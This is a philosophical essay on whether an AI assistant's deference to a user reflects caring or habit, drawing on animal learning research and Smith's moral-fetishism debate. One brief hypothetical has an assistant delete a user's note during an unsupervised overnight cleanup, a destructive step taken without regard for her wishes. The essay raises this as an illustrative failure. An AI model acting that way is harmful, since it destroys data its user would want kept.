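*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that behaved strangely on an omission schedule. The bird had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. Under the new schedule, a peck cancelled the food for that trial. The signal stopped predicting food, and the bird gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, so the signal predicted food again and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

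The bird pecked more when the signal predicted food and less when it didn't, but the effect of pecking on whether food came never guided its behavior. If it had pecked in order to get food, getting food when it held back would have given it a reason to keep holding back.

### The exchange with Allen and Bekoff

Drawing on experiments like these, Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990, and again in their 1995 paper, that we should not explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action rests on both. The evidence must show that the animal believes the action will cause some result, that it wants that result, and that the action follows rationally from this belief and desire.

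An animal can pursue an outcome without reflecting on its reasons. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill describes someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. The runner may not know whether they are trying to reach the door in time or to get the driver to notice and wait. The running still has a purpose, and rats can act with a purpose in this sense too.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test in isolation a hypothesis about what an animal believes. If the animal fails the test, the experimenter can always save the hypothesis by changing a background assumption, such as one about what else the animal wants. They also thought Heyes and Dickinson had paid too little attention to how the animal evolved and how it lives in the wild.

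Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed any single experiment could be decisive, and had even given an example of how one could mislead. Suppose a researcher makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to work harder for sugar water, and sees no change in their behavior. The researcher might conclude that the rats don't act on desires. But Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that rats do change their behavior if they have had a chance to consume both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, thirst doesn't change what the rats do, so the result is a false negative.

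Heyes and Dickinson worried more about errors in the opposite direction. People so readily explain behavior by beliefs and desires that they do it even for sunflowers turning toward the sun. If no result could count against such an explanation, they argued, nobody could take it seriously as a claim about what is going on inside the animal. The temptation to explain behavior this way is surely stronger with a language model, which can generate fluent English statements that it wants to help.

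Allen and Bekoff also offered a way to explain behavior on omission schedules. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept running toward a food bowl that retreated as they approached. They still reached food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. The pigeon's cycles are evidence against a similar explanation of its pecking, because the pecking came back after trials on which the bird had got food by not pecking. Those trials should have weakened any belief that pecking produces food.

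A further objection was that an action might fail the tests and still come from a state that is about something. A predator may carry a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings, whether or not every resulting movement follows rationally from what these represent. Heyes and Dickinson granted that this could happen but asked how anyone would know. An animal well adapted to its surroundings will look rational in the usual situations even if it has no beliefs about what its actions do, because evolution may have shaped it to act that way. They concluded that researchers can tell whether an animal has such beliefs only when its actions have effects they would not normally have.

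That conclusion seems right about behavioral evidence for beliefs about what actions cause, but it does not show that every kind of wanting requires such beliefs. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) warns against fixing the definition of a mental state before doing the research. Early chemists could recognize gold by its color and density, but if they had defined gold by those properties, they would have prejudged what it was. They needed to compare many samples before they could explain gold by its atomic structure. Wanting in AI systems might similarly take a form that tests designed for rats don't detect.

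Millikan's idea that desires have functions extends to actions. As Butterfill explains her account, when a man buys lilies to cheer up a friend, the purchase has that function if similar gifts cheered people up in the past and he buys lilies now because they did. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* draws a similar conclusion about habits, which exist because they used to bring rewards. So an action, perhaps including an assistant's booking, can be done for the sake of a result without any thought of that result.

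Someone who thinks caring requires pursuing an outcome can accept all this and still deny that the assistant cares. A host's habit of pouring wine may have pleased guests in the past, but a host who cares about this guest stops pouring when she says she has had enough.

### Applying the two tests to deference

The comparison with animal experiments can clarify how a belief-tracking test resembles and differs from a devaluation test, though no animal experiment can establish whether an AI assistant cares about its users.

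For a caring assistant, the likeness is close. We can write the value it places on an outcome as

V(o) = Σ b(w) × S(o, w)

where the sum runs over the wishes Mara might have. The assistant then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a, x) × V(o)

where the sum runs over outcomes. This is the same formula as before, with the terms about wishes grouped together. When the assistant is 80% confident that Mara wants a morning meeting, a morning meeting is worth 0.8 to it and an afternoon one 0.2. If its confidence drops to 20%, these values swap. P hasn't changed at all. The researcher has devalued morning meetings, and the assistant stops requesting them, much as a rat stops pressing for pellets that it no longer likes.

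The deferring assistant makes the same switch, but it may do so without placing a value on meetings. The inferred wish is one of the inputs to g, the function that training gave it, and an input can work simply as a cue. For example, a rat can learn to press the left lever when a light is red and the right lever when it is green, so that it changes levers when the light changes. No psychologist would call this a devaluation test, because the rat's training included what to do for each color.

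Adams and Dickinson's result was informative because their rats had never pressed the lever while disliking the food it produced. An assistant trained with many users, however, has had a lot of practice at changing its response when the inferred wish changes. Højmark and colleagues made the test harder by using documents, separate from the task itself, to teach their models invented preferences. Each preference was new to the models, but the general relation between what someone prefers and what to produce for them may not have been. General deference is by definition a disposition to apply that relation to new wishes.

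The comparison also fails because the caring assistant's desire that Mara get what she wants is just as strong after she changes her mind, even though a morning meeting no longer satisfies it. A closer parallel to spoiling the rats' food would be to make the assistant care less about whether she gets what she wants, and then see whether it makes less effort on her behalf. It is hard to see how a researcher could do this without also retraining the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

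The remaining test concerns what actions cause, and for Mara's assistant that test is the reversed calendar. An assistant that kept requesting the morning because it had only learned to match the slot's name to the wish would resemble the pigeon. The assistant would be tracking the inferred wish and the pigeon the signal for food. Both are relevant, but neither the assistant nor the pigeon would be using information about how its own action affects the result.

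Heyes and Dickinson's point about normal situations applies to trained networks with little change, with training in place of evolution. As long as calendars work as they did in training, the matching assistant looks as if it is pursuing Mara's satisfaction. Contingency tests for AI systems therefore have to break the connection between matching the calendar and satisfying her. Even then, an assistant might switch to afternoons only because its training included many notices about broken calendars, so the notice itself could be the cue to switch.

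The warning about false negatives also applies here. An assistant that reads the notice and still requests the morning may not have understood the notice, or may doubt that it is true. Before concluding that the assistant ignores consequences, a researcher could ask it to predict which half of the day each request will produce. If it predicts correctly and still requests the morning, the problem is in how it uses what it knows. And if Dickinson and Pérez's account of two systems working side by side applies to networks at all, the same assistant might request the right slot under some conditions and the wrong one under others.

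### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 lookup table is a reason to think that an assistant could pass every such test and still not be pursuing anything. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that a person could have in an hour. When a judge types a line, a machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types the next line in it. For an hour the machine would seem as intelligent as a person, but the programmers would already have done all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

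A big enough table could also handle Mara's case, with an entry for each thing she might want and for every possible fault in her calendar. When the notice about the reversed calendar arrived, the machine would look up the right entry and request the afternoon. It would pass the test of value and the test of what actions cause without expecting anything to happen. If caring requires pursuing an outcome, then Dickinson's tests provide evidence of caring but do not define it. Someone who thinks the right dispositions are enough must either say that the table cares or add a condition about how the behavior comes about.

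The usual reply is that a trained network, unlike a table of this kind, has to work out most of its answers because it cannot store them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^300 of these made sense as a request, a table would need 10^100 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store that many answers.

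Block's argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to build the table, because he was asking what intelligence is. The reply matters more to someone who has to judge a real assistant. If a network handles many kinds of fault that are unlike anything in its training, it is more likely to be using some information about what its actions cause than looking up stored answers. But a system can also work out its answers without using information about their results. "Request the slot whose name matches the wish" is a very short rule that would serve millions of users with working calendars, and after the fault it would get Mara an afternoon meeting nine times out of ten.

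## The view that "habit" names several separable properties

Someone who asks whether an assistant's deference is a habit could be asking how the assistant learned it, what makes the assistant take on the goal of serving someone, or how it chooses actions once it has that goal. On the third view, a system can be habitual in one of these respects and not in the others, so the question may have no single answer. Mara's assistant might have learned deference only because it was rewarded in training, and might take on the goal of serving her automatically whenever she types a request, but still work out for itself what to do about a reversed calendar.

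### Stored values and predicted consequences

Much of the evidence for this view comes from research on two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner keeps a score Q(a) for how well each action a has paid. After each attempt it moves the score toward the reward r that it received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The learner stores nothing about what the action leads to, so it chooses quickly, but when the world changes it has to learn new scores by trial and error.

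A model-based learner stores the chance P(s | a) that action a leads to state s, along with the value V(s) of being in that state. It works out the value of an action when it needs it:

Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

The sum runs over states. It has the same shape as the sum that a caring assistant uses to choose a meeting slot.

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. Stored values are enough for the usual route. If your partner asks you to pick up toilet paper, you need a map of the area to plan a route past the shop. Planning adapts better to such changes but takes more time and effort. Researchers commonly equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based learning. The third view holds that this treats several distinctions as one.

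### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments yield only a few informative trials per animal. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised a task in 2011 that yields hundreds. In one version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to planet X 70% of the time and to planet Y the other 30%, and ship B does the reverse. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

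The rare flights distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose every score and value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player takes ship A, makes a rare flight to planet Y, and gets treasure, which counts as a reward of 1.

A model-free player credits the ship, so A's score rises to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5, and the player takes A again. A model-based player credits the planet, so Y's value rises to 0.75. Ship A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and ship B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. This player switches to B, which usually goes to Y.

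People both repeat rewarded choices and plan. According to Kool and colleagues, a reward makes adults more likely to repeat their choice, but the effect is weaker when the reward follows a rare flight. Children show almost no sign of planning, and adults who have to hold numbers in memory while they play largely stop planning too.

### A planner's behavior from model-free training

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a version of this task to a recurrent network, a kind of neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. They trained it with a model-free method. One action led to the first of two states 75% of the time, and the other led there 25% of the time. One state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The better state was chosen at random at the start of each ten-trial episode.

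The researchers then froze the network's weights and tested it on new episodes. It still adapted within each episode. After a reward that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch choices, a pattern that psychologists attribute to planning. When the researchers withheld information about rewards, the network did no better than chance.

So a model-free training method can produce a system that doesn't choose in the simple model-free way. An assistant's deference therefore doesn't have to be a habit just because training reinforced whatever was rewarded. It is less clear whether the network was really planning, and Wang and colleagues cautioned that its behavior had other possible explanations.

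### Habits that pass for planning

Those other explanations come from Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, who simulated several kinds of agent on the two-step task. They found that planning gave almost no advantage in the original version. Their planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. They therefore also used a simpler version, in which the common transition had a probability of 80%. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version the planner received a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

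In the simpler version, however, even the plain model-free agent seemed to plan. When its scores clearly favored one action, that action was usually the better one, and the better action more often led to a reward after a common transition or to no reward after a rare one. The agent was already likely to repeat its choice on those trials, so the transition seemed to have influenced it. Correcting statistically for whether the agent had chosen the better action removed this false sign of planning.

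No such correction works for an agent that Akam and colleagues called "reward-as-cue". This agent treats the place where it last found a reward as a signal for what to do next. It learns to choose A after a reward in state X and B after a reward in state Y, and to do the opposite when it finds no reward. The table compares what each agent chooses next after choosing A.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free agent | Planner | Reward-as-cue agent |
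|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to X, reward | A | A | A |
| Common transition to X, no reward | B | B | B |
| Rare transition to Y, reward | A | B | B |
| Rare transition to Y, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, although the reward-as-cue agent has only a fixed set of responses and never predicts where an action will lead. Researchers can still identify it by checking the effect of earlier trials, since only the latest trial affects its choice.

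The "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from the planner. It is built to assume that one of the two states is currently more rewarding, and it uses the results of many trials to estimate which one. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if X is probably the better state and B if Y is. It earned about as much reward as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting mathematical models to their choices, but the simulated sessions had 10,000 trials each, while people typically do about 200. The researchers doubted that most people in earlier studies had used such strategies, because those people had little practice and knew how the task worked. They were more worried that heavily trained animals might use them.

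A trained assistant has had far more practice than any laboratory animal. The latent-state agent closely resembles an assistant that matches slot names to wishes. It gathers evidence about a hidden fact, forms a sensible belief, and then responds to that belief in a fixed way. If the hidden fact is what Mara wants, this is general deference in its most habitual form. The agent could infer her wishes as well as a caring assistant does, and only the step from belief to action would be a habit. Akam and colleagues made a similar point about commuters, who may plan their route at first but later just check whether it is rush hour and take the route that usually works best.

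Wang and colleagues' network could have used this strategy too, because the transition probabilities never changed and the rewards could be arranged in only two ways. The network had evidently learned to do more than repeat whichever action had just been rewarded, but it may not have predicted where its actions would lead.

### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggested fixing this by changing where the actions lead. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) tried it with 17 mice. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which lit up a port on the left or right, and a poke there sometimes produced water. The top port might light up the left one 80% of the time, but every so often this reversed and it usually lit up the right one. A mouse that had learned "water on the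 left means poke the top" would then go wrong, much as an assistant that matches slot names to wishes goes wrong when Mara's calendar reverses.

Across 230,237 trials, the mice adapted to both kinds of change, somewhat faster when the transitions reversed (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than when the payoffs did (22.7 trials). They were also more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition, whether or not they got water. This makes sense for an animal learning where its actions lead, since a common transition confirms that the chosen port leads where it expected. A simulated model-free agent showed little of this tendency. The model that best fitted the mice combined planning, model-free learning, forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

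The remedy makes a fixed rule harder to learn, but not impossible. The mice faced three arrangements of payoffs and two of transitions, which made six combinations. An animal that could work out which combination it was in could still look up the right port without predicting anything. That would be hard for a mouse after three weeks of training, but a large neural network could easily store millions of such responses.

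### Choosing a goal by habit

Experiments on the two-step task mostly test how a system selects actions. The system also has to choose its goals, and planning is a poor way to do that because there are so many candidates. Kool and colleagues imagine someone who goes through them alphabetically, starting with absconding with an aardvark. It would be quicker to store how rewarding each goal has been in each kind of situation, pick the one with the best record, and plan only how to reach it. A journalist might pursue the goal of getting interviews every day because it has always been rewarding. But getting an interview with a president takes very different steps from getting one with a dissident, so the journalist has to plan each one afresh.

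Cushman and Morris (2015) tested whether people choose goals in this way in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. On each trial, participants chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Each action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state. On the trials that mattered, a participant chose, say, action 1, reached the green state by chance, and found a reward there.

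A pure planner should ignore this reward when choosing its next action, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A learner that stores scores only for actions should become more likely to choose action 1 but not action 3. If the participant had been aiming for blue, however, and the reward strengthened that goal, action 3 should also become more likely, because it is another way to reach blue. Across several experiments, participants did also become more likely to choose action 3. They apparently treated "get to blue" as a goal that had been rewarded, even though blue had nothing to do with the reward, and then chose whichever available action would get them there.

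In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) found that people kept setting goals that had earned rewards even when they knew the rewards were irrelevant to their present situation. Rewards also influenced which options came to mind. Someone trying to give up coffee might similarly keep setting out to get some, and be resourceful about finding an open café.

Another study gives a reason to doubt that such goals are habits. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge the color, shape or movement of a field of moving shapes, with a symbol on each trial showing which to judge. Correct answers earned money 85% of the time for one kind of judgment and 15% of the time for the others. After a break, the researchers told participants that there would be no more rewards.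 Participants were still slightly faster at the judgment that had been rewarded more often, and their odds of getting it right were about 15% higher.

If that goal had become a habit in the full sense, it should also have interfered when people had to make one of the other judgments, but Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign that it did. Reward seems to have made people better at carrying out the goal without making them less flexible. However, the symbol always specified the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about which goal people would have chosen themselves.

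### Habits that planning produces

A plan can also select a habit. A person may decide to make coffee because they want some, then go through the familiar steps without thinking about each one. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, discuss the proposal that much behavior that looks model-free consists of practiced sequences like this, which a planner selects as a whole. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, looked for this in the two-step task. A player who got treasure by taking ship A and then choosing the alien on the left might decide to repeat the whole sequence. By taking A again, the player would seem to ignore that the flight had been a rare one. So planning can look like habit in this task, as well as the reverse.

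Planning can also train a habit. In Dyna, a scheme the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, a system uses its model of the world to imagine experiences, and a model-free learner learns from them as if they were real. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto that looked for this in people. Participants first learned that action A was better than action B in a starting state. Later, without returning to that state, they learned that A led to a worse place than B did. Finally, they went back to the starting state, after the experimenters had told them that only their choice there would count.

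Participants' preferences shifted toward B. Ordinary model-free learning doesn't predict this shift because they had never experienced the two steps together, and ordinary planning doesn't predict it because the second step no longer mattered. A demanding mental task weakened the shift if participants did it while learning about the second step, but had no effect if they did it during the final choice. Apparently they had done the thinking earlier and could use its results as stored values when they made the final choice. The Minecraft assistant that performed just as well without its search had similarly learned by imitating that search.

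### Scales between habit and planning

If habit and planning mix so easily, they may be two ends of a scale. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose a scale based on how far ahead the system looks. The system predicts the rewards of its next k steps and then uses a stored value for the state it expects to have reached:

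value of a plan = predicted rewards over k steps + stored value of the state where the plan ends

This is pure habit when k = 0 and pure planning when k has no limit. In a three-step version of the task, people seemed to plan for the second step but rely on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for both. An assistant with k = 1 might correctly predict which slot the faulty calendar will book for Mara, but not that her colleagues will move the meeting afterward.

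How far ahead a system looks may depend on what has worked before. Held et al. (2025) trained people on tasks with two starting points that led to the same places. Some people switched often between the starting points, which made it useful to think about where each action led. Others mostly stayed with the same one, so they could simply repeat what had worked. In a later test, those who had switched more often planned more. They planned by choosing actions that served their goals, but how much they relied on planning depended on their past experience.

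Another scale is description length, the number of bits needed to write down how a system chooses. A simple habit, such as matching the slot's name to the wish, has a short description. But suppose a calendar could have any combination of 20 faults. A table of fixed responses covering every combination for each of Mara's two possible wishes would need 2^21 entries, or about two million. A planner would need only a description of each fault and a procedure for combining them. Planning can therefore have the shorter description in a changeable world, which is the idea behind the compression objection to goal reductionism. The two scales don't always agree, since neither the slot-matching rule nor the two-million-entry table involves looking ahead, yet the rule is very short and the table very long.

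A single scale from habit to planning also hides differences between systems in the middle. Akam, Costa and Dayan mention the "successor representation", in which an agent stores, for each action, which states it tends to end up in later. The agent can recalculate immediately if one of those states becomes less valuable, but it has to relearn its predictions if the action starts leading somewhere else. It would therefore pass a devaluation test and, at least at first, fail a contingency reversal.

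### Whether to keep the word narrow

One objection is that this stretches the word "habit". Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) note that in most modern accounts a habit is a response that a context triggers directly. In an example they discuss, a professor heads for the usual door of an office building despite knowing that it is closed for renovation. On reaching the barrier, the professor remembers and walks around to another entrance. The habit and the goal of getting to the office operate side by side, and we need not call the goal habitual too.

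We could reserve "habit" for cases like the professor's, but we would still need words for a goal that a situation triggers and for a disposition acquired through reward. Even the narrow sense covers more than one property. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* treats goal-driven versus habitual behavior and controlled versus automatic behavior as separate contrasts, because a person can pursue a goal with hardly any mental effort.

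A more serious objection is that these properties may usually occur together. In Manusky and colleagues' mice, for example, sensitivity to the value of the drink and to the effect of pressing appeared and disappeared together. If this is generally true of habits in mammals, the single word is useful for mammals. But the properties may occur together because of how mammalian brains are built, and there is little reason to expect the same grouping in the habits of trained networks.

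### An assistant with a habitual goal

For general deference, the most important possibility is the arrangement that Cushman and Morris found in people. An assistant could adopt the goal "serve the inferred wish" by habit and then pursue it by planning. In a situation x, it would first choose the goal G with the highest stored value H(x, G), based on how much reward each goal had brought in similar situations during training. If it chose the goal of serving Mara's wish, it would then select its action by the formula for de dicto caring. As long as it keeps choosing that goal, it does just what a caring assistant would do, even when her calendar is reversed.

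A difference could appear in situations that don't trigger the goal of doing what people want. Suppose the assistant is clearing old entries from a shared calendar overnight, with no user present, and finds a note that Mara would obviously want to keep. Training may have rewarded thoroughness in jobs like this, so the assistant follows the goal "clear the old entries" and plans an efficient way to delete everything. If anything had led it to consider Mara's wishes, it could have predicted that she would be upset.

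On the view that general deference is caring, it doesn't matter that reward taught the assistant when to adopt the goal. The assistant cares about Mara's wishes if the goal takes priority in nearly every situation where they are at stake. If it takes priority only when she types a request, the assistant cares to a limited extent, like a person who is attentive to friends when they are present but forgets them otherwise. Human caring also depends on reminders, so an occasional lapse wouldn't mean the assistant doesn't care.

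If caring requires pursuing an outcome, it is less obvious whether the assistant cares. Its bookings meet Dickinson's two criteria, because they depend on what it expects them to cause and on how much it currently values the result. But it did not adopt the goal because of any result it expected from doing so. Calling its deference a higher-level habit for that reason sets too strict a standard, because people adopt some goals for the sake of other goals, but the chain has to end with something they want for its own sake. To care about Mara de dicto is to want her to get what she wants without needing a further reason. If a cue-triggered goal could never count as caring, much human caring would not count either.

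A car's navigation system makes it harder to stop there. It plans a route to whatever destination the driver enters and finds another when a road is closed, but few people would say that it wants the driver to get home. A defender of the second view could reply that the destination has no value to the navigation system, which would also plan a route off a pier if its map showed a road there. Mara's assistant may be no different, since its planning might serve whichever goal the situation supplied, and "serve the inferred wish" might be the one that user requests supply.

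On the third view, we can describe this assistant fully without settling whether it cares. It learned its deference from reward, certain situations trigger its goal of serving Mara, and it plans how to achieve that goal. Each part of this description predicts a different kind of failure. If the assistant chooses actions by habit, it will go wrong when they stop having their usual effects. If it chooses goals by habit, it may adapt to that change and still go wrong when a situation calls for concern about Mara but doesn't resemble those in which serving her was rewarded.

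## Why tracking a belief does not reveal the motive

The three views of deference disagree first about what we can infer when behavior follows a belief. On the view that general deference is caring, wanting consists in such behavior, provided it is reliable and varied enough. On the other two views, the same behavior could have several sources, not all of which amount to wanting. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar inference since Michael Smith published *The Moral Problem* in 1994, but their debate concerns people and beliefs about what is morally right.

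### The voter who changes parties

Suppose a voter believes it is right to vote for the libertarians and wants to. A friend then convinces the voter that it is right to vote for the social democrats instead. Smith says the voter will now want to vote for the social democrats, provided the voter is "good and strong-willed". Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, explains that Smith meant by this phrase only that a person's motives reliably follow their moral judgments and that they don't suffer from weakness of will or anything similar.

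Internalists explain the change by saying that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. In Smith's version, anyone who judges an act to be right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational, so a rational voter who forms a new judgment also gains a new motive. Externalists think the connection is contingent, so a perfectly rational person could judge an act to be right and not care. They therefore need something besides the judgment to explain why the voter's motives changed.

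Smith considers whether a desire to do what is right could explain the voter's new motive. Read de re, this was a desire to vote for the libertarians, which the voter happened to think right, and it can't explain the new motive. As Lillehammer notes in setting out the argument, externalists think a change of judgment has no implications for motivation by itself, so the voter might still want to vote for the libertarians while believing it wrong. A de dicto desire to do whatever is right explains the change easily, since the voter has wanted the same thing all along and now has a new belief about how to achieve it.

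Smith thinks this explanation misdescribes good people. They care directly about honesty, fairness and the well-being of their friends, whereas the externalist's good person would care about these things only because it is right to. Smith calls such motivation "a fetish or moral vice" and compares it with Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. The man has "one thought too many" if he has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife.

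In 1996 Smith added the example of a friend from graduate school who had believed that it was always right to maximize happiness. Over the years, arguments convinced the friend that it is sometimes right to give extra benefits to family and friends, and his motives changed to match. An externalist seems committed to saying that the only thing he ever wanted for its own sake was to do what was right, and that he cared about total happiness, and later about his family, as means to that end. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, separates Smith's complaint that this account misdescribes the friend's psychology from his complaint that nobody motivated this way would be morally perfect. The complaints need separate answers, because the account could be accurate even if such a person would be morally imperfect.

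### Desires that serve a general desire

The de dicto desire can explain the voter's change only if it has what Lillehammer calls universal scope, meaning that it is a desire to do every right act, not just some right act or other. A desire is derived if a person has it only because it serves another desire, as when someone wants to buy a ticket only because they want to travel. Smith's fetishist has only one underived moral desire, the universal one, and so wants to vote for the social democrats only because doing so is a way of doing whatever is right.

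A friend of Mara's might have a general desire that if Mara wants something, she gets it. The friend would then want to make her tea when she wants tea and to leave when she wants to be alone, and both aims would derive from the general desire. Taken literally, the friend could also satisfy that desire by talking Mara out of her wishes. Someone who cared about her would presumably not count that as a success, so the general desire leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by caring about someone's wishes.

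### Other explanations of the same change

The voter's motive may change without any desire about rightness. Suppose the voter wanted to reduce poverty and thought libertarian policies would do it, until the friend persuaded them that social democratic policies would do it better. The desire to reduce poverty and the new factual belief together explain the change in motive. Strandberg's *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (2007) offers externalists this kind of explanation, using the example of someone who starts giving money to beggars after learning that they won't spend it on drugs.

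It is harder to apply when people change their minds about what makes acts right. Strandberg replies that these people often already have the desire their new view calls for. Someone who used to think that acts are right because they encourage self-reliance might come to think that acts are right because they help people in need, and might have wanted to help such people all along. Externalists would then need to appeal to the de dicto desire only for people who did not already want to do what they now think is right.

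A desire can match what is right across many situations without the person thinking about rightness. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, describes Jules, who tries a "Big Kahuna" burger and then craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. The desire isn't de re in the usual sense, because Jules doesn't want one particular burger, and it isn't de dicto, because Jules doesn't think of these burgers by that name. Similarly, someone might want to do any act that has the features that make acts right, without thinking of those acts as right.

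Lillehammer proposes that a moral judgment may directly cause a new desire that is not derived from an existing one. After experiencing the horrors of war, a person who had been indifferent to human life may come to care about suffering for its own sake. Similarly, reflection can lead someone to believe that an act is right, and that belief can then cause a desire to do it. This differs from Smith's internalism because a person whose belief fails to cause the desire need not be irrational.

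Smith could ask why good people's motives follow their judgments so reliably. Lillehammer answers that externalists need no further principle to explain this. We call people good and strong-willed only if their motives reliably follow their judgments, and what makes them reliable depends on their psychology. Similarly, punctual people arrive on time by definition, but one may rely on an alarm clock while another dreads being late. This answer explains little about how the voter's mind works, but Smith's principle doesn't explain much more, since it is only the claim that people whose motives fail to follow their judgments are irrational.

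James Dreier gave externalists two more detailed models in 2000. According to *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025), one describes a "morally suggestible" person, who acquires an underived desire to do whatever they come to believe is right. This model fails when the person is unsure what is right, so Dreier preferred a model with a second-order desire (a desire to have certain desires).

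Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, retells Dreier's example of David, who comes to believe that it is right to stop using chimpanzees in medical research. David also wants to desire to do what he judges right, and this gives him a desire to stop using them. From then on the new desire motivates him on its own, and may lead him to look for substitutes or try to stop other researchers. He wants to end the use of chimpanzees unconditionally, rather than only so long as ending it is right.

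That independence is a problem if David changes his mind again. A person whose motives track their judgments has to lose old motives as well as gain new ones. If someone persuades David that the research is justified after all, a desire that no longer depends on his judgment won't disappear by itself. The second-order desire might remove it, but then the second-order desire would have a larger and more lasting role than Dreier intended.

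Zhang objects that Dreier's model turns into internalism, because the second-order desire makes a person's moral desires more coherent and rationality therefore requires it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord had already doubted that general desires make people more rational. Someone who wants coffee ice cream, for example, is no more rational for also wanting ice cream in general. Whoever is right, a second-order desire could still produce the voter's change of motive. Kauppinen's objection does more damage to Dreier's account of ordinary people, since it seems unlikely that everyone whose motives follow their judgments has such an elaborate desire.

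### Kauppinen's three routes

Kauppinen thinks that motives come to follow judgments in different ways in different people. In some cases both may have a common cause, such as a change in moral intuition, which is Kauppinen's term for an emotional impression that something is right or wrong. A person may have such an impression without believing it. Philip, Kauppinen's version of Smith's graduate school friend, might have given up utilitarianism because certain cases made it seem right to favor his family. The change in his intuitions would then have changed both his belief and his motive, without either causing the other.

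A rational disposition can also make motivation follow moral belief, much as Smith describes. People with a firm grasp of moral concepts understand, at least implicitly, that judging an act to be right gives them a reason to do it, and if they are rational they want to do it. Kauppinen doesn't think this applies to everyone who has moral beliefs, because some people understand moral concepts only well enough to use them, as someone might call a ball spherical without being able to infer much from that.

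The last route is the desire to do whatever is right. Frank has no moral intuitions and treats Michael as a guru on moral questions. When Michael tells him that it is right to put family and friends first, Frank believes it, although it seems neither right nor wrong to him. He then starts to favor them because he wants to do whatever is right. Smith's complaint about false description is weak here, because it is hard to see what else would explain Frank's change.

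Philip and Frank could behave alike as long as Philip's beliefs agreed with his intuitions. They would differ if Philip accepted a moral claim that didn't feel right to him. Huckleberry Finn is in roughly this position. He believes he ought to turn in Jim, the escaped slave traveling with him, and he would have done so if he had Frank's psychology. But he can't bring himself to do it, and Kauppinen guesses that it doesn't seem right to him.

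### Derived and underived desires

The explanations differ on what would happen to the voter's new motive if the voter stopped caring about doing right as such but kept the same beliefs about the parties.

| Explanation | Is the desire to vote for the social democrats derived? | Would it survive the loss of the general desire? |
|---|---|---|
| De dicto desire to do whatever is right | Yes, from that desire | No |
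| Smith's rational disposition | No | Yes, since it never depended on such a desire |
| Direct causation by the judgment | No | Yes |
| Second-order desire | No | Yes, but later judgments would not produce new desires |
| Earlier desire to reduce poverty | Yes, from the desire to reduce poverty | Yes |
| Common cause | No | Yes |

The vote is the same in every row, so to tell the rows apart we would need to know what happens when one of the supposed causes is missing. Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and meets a charming stranger at a party. For the moment she is indifferent to her husband's feelings, but she believes that an affair would be wrong and wants to do what is right, so she goes home. If she had also lost the desire to do what is right, nothing in the story would have stopped her. A woman who still cared about her husband's feelings would have had another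 reason to go home.

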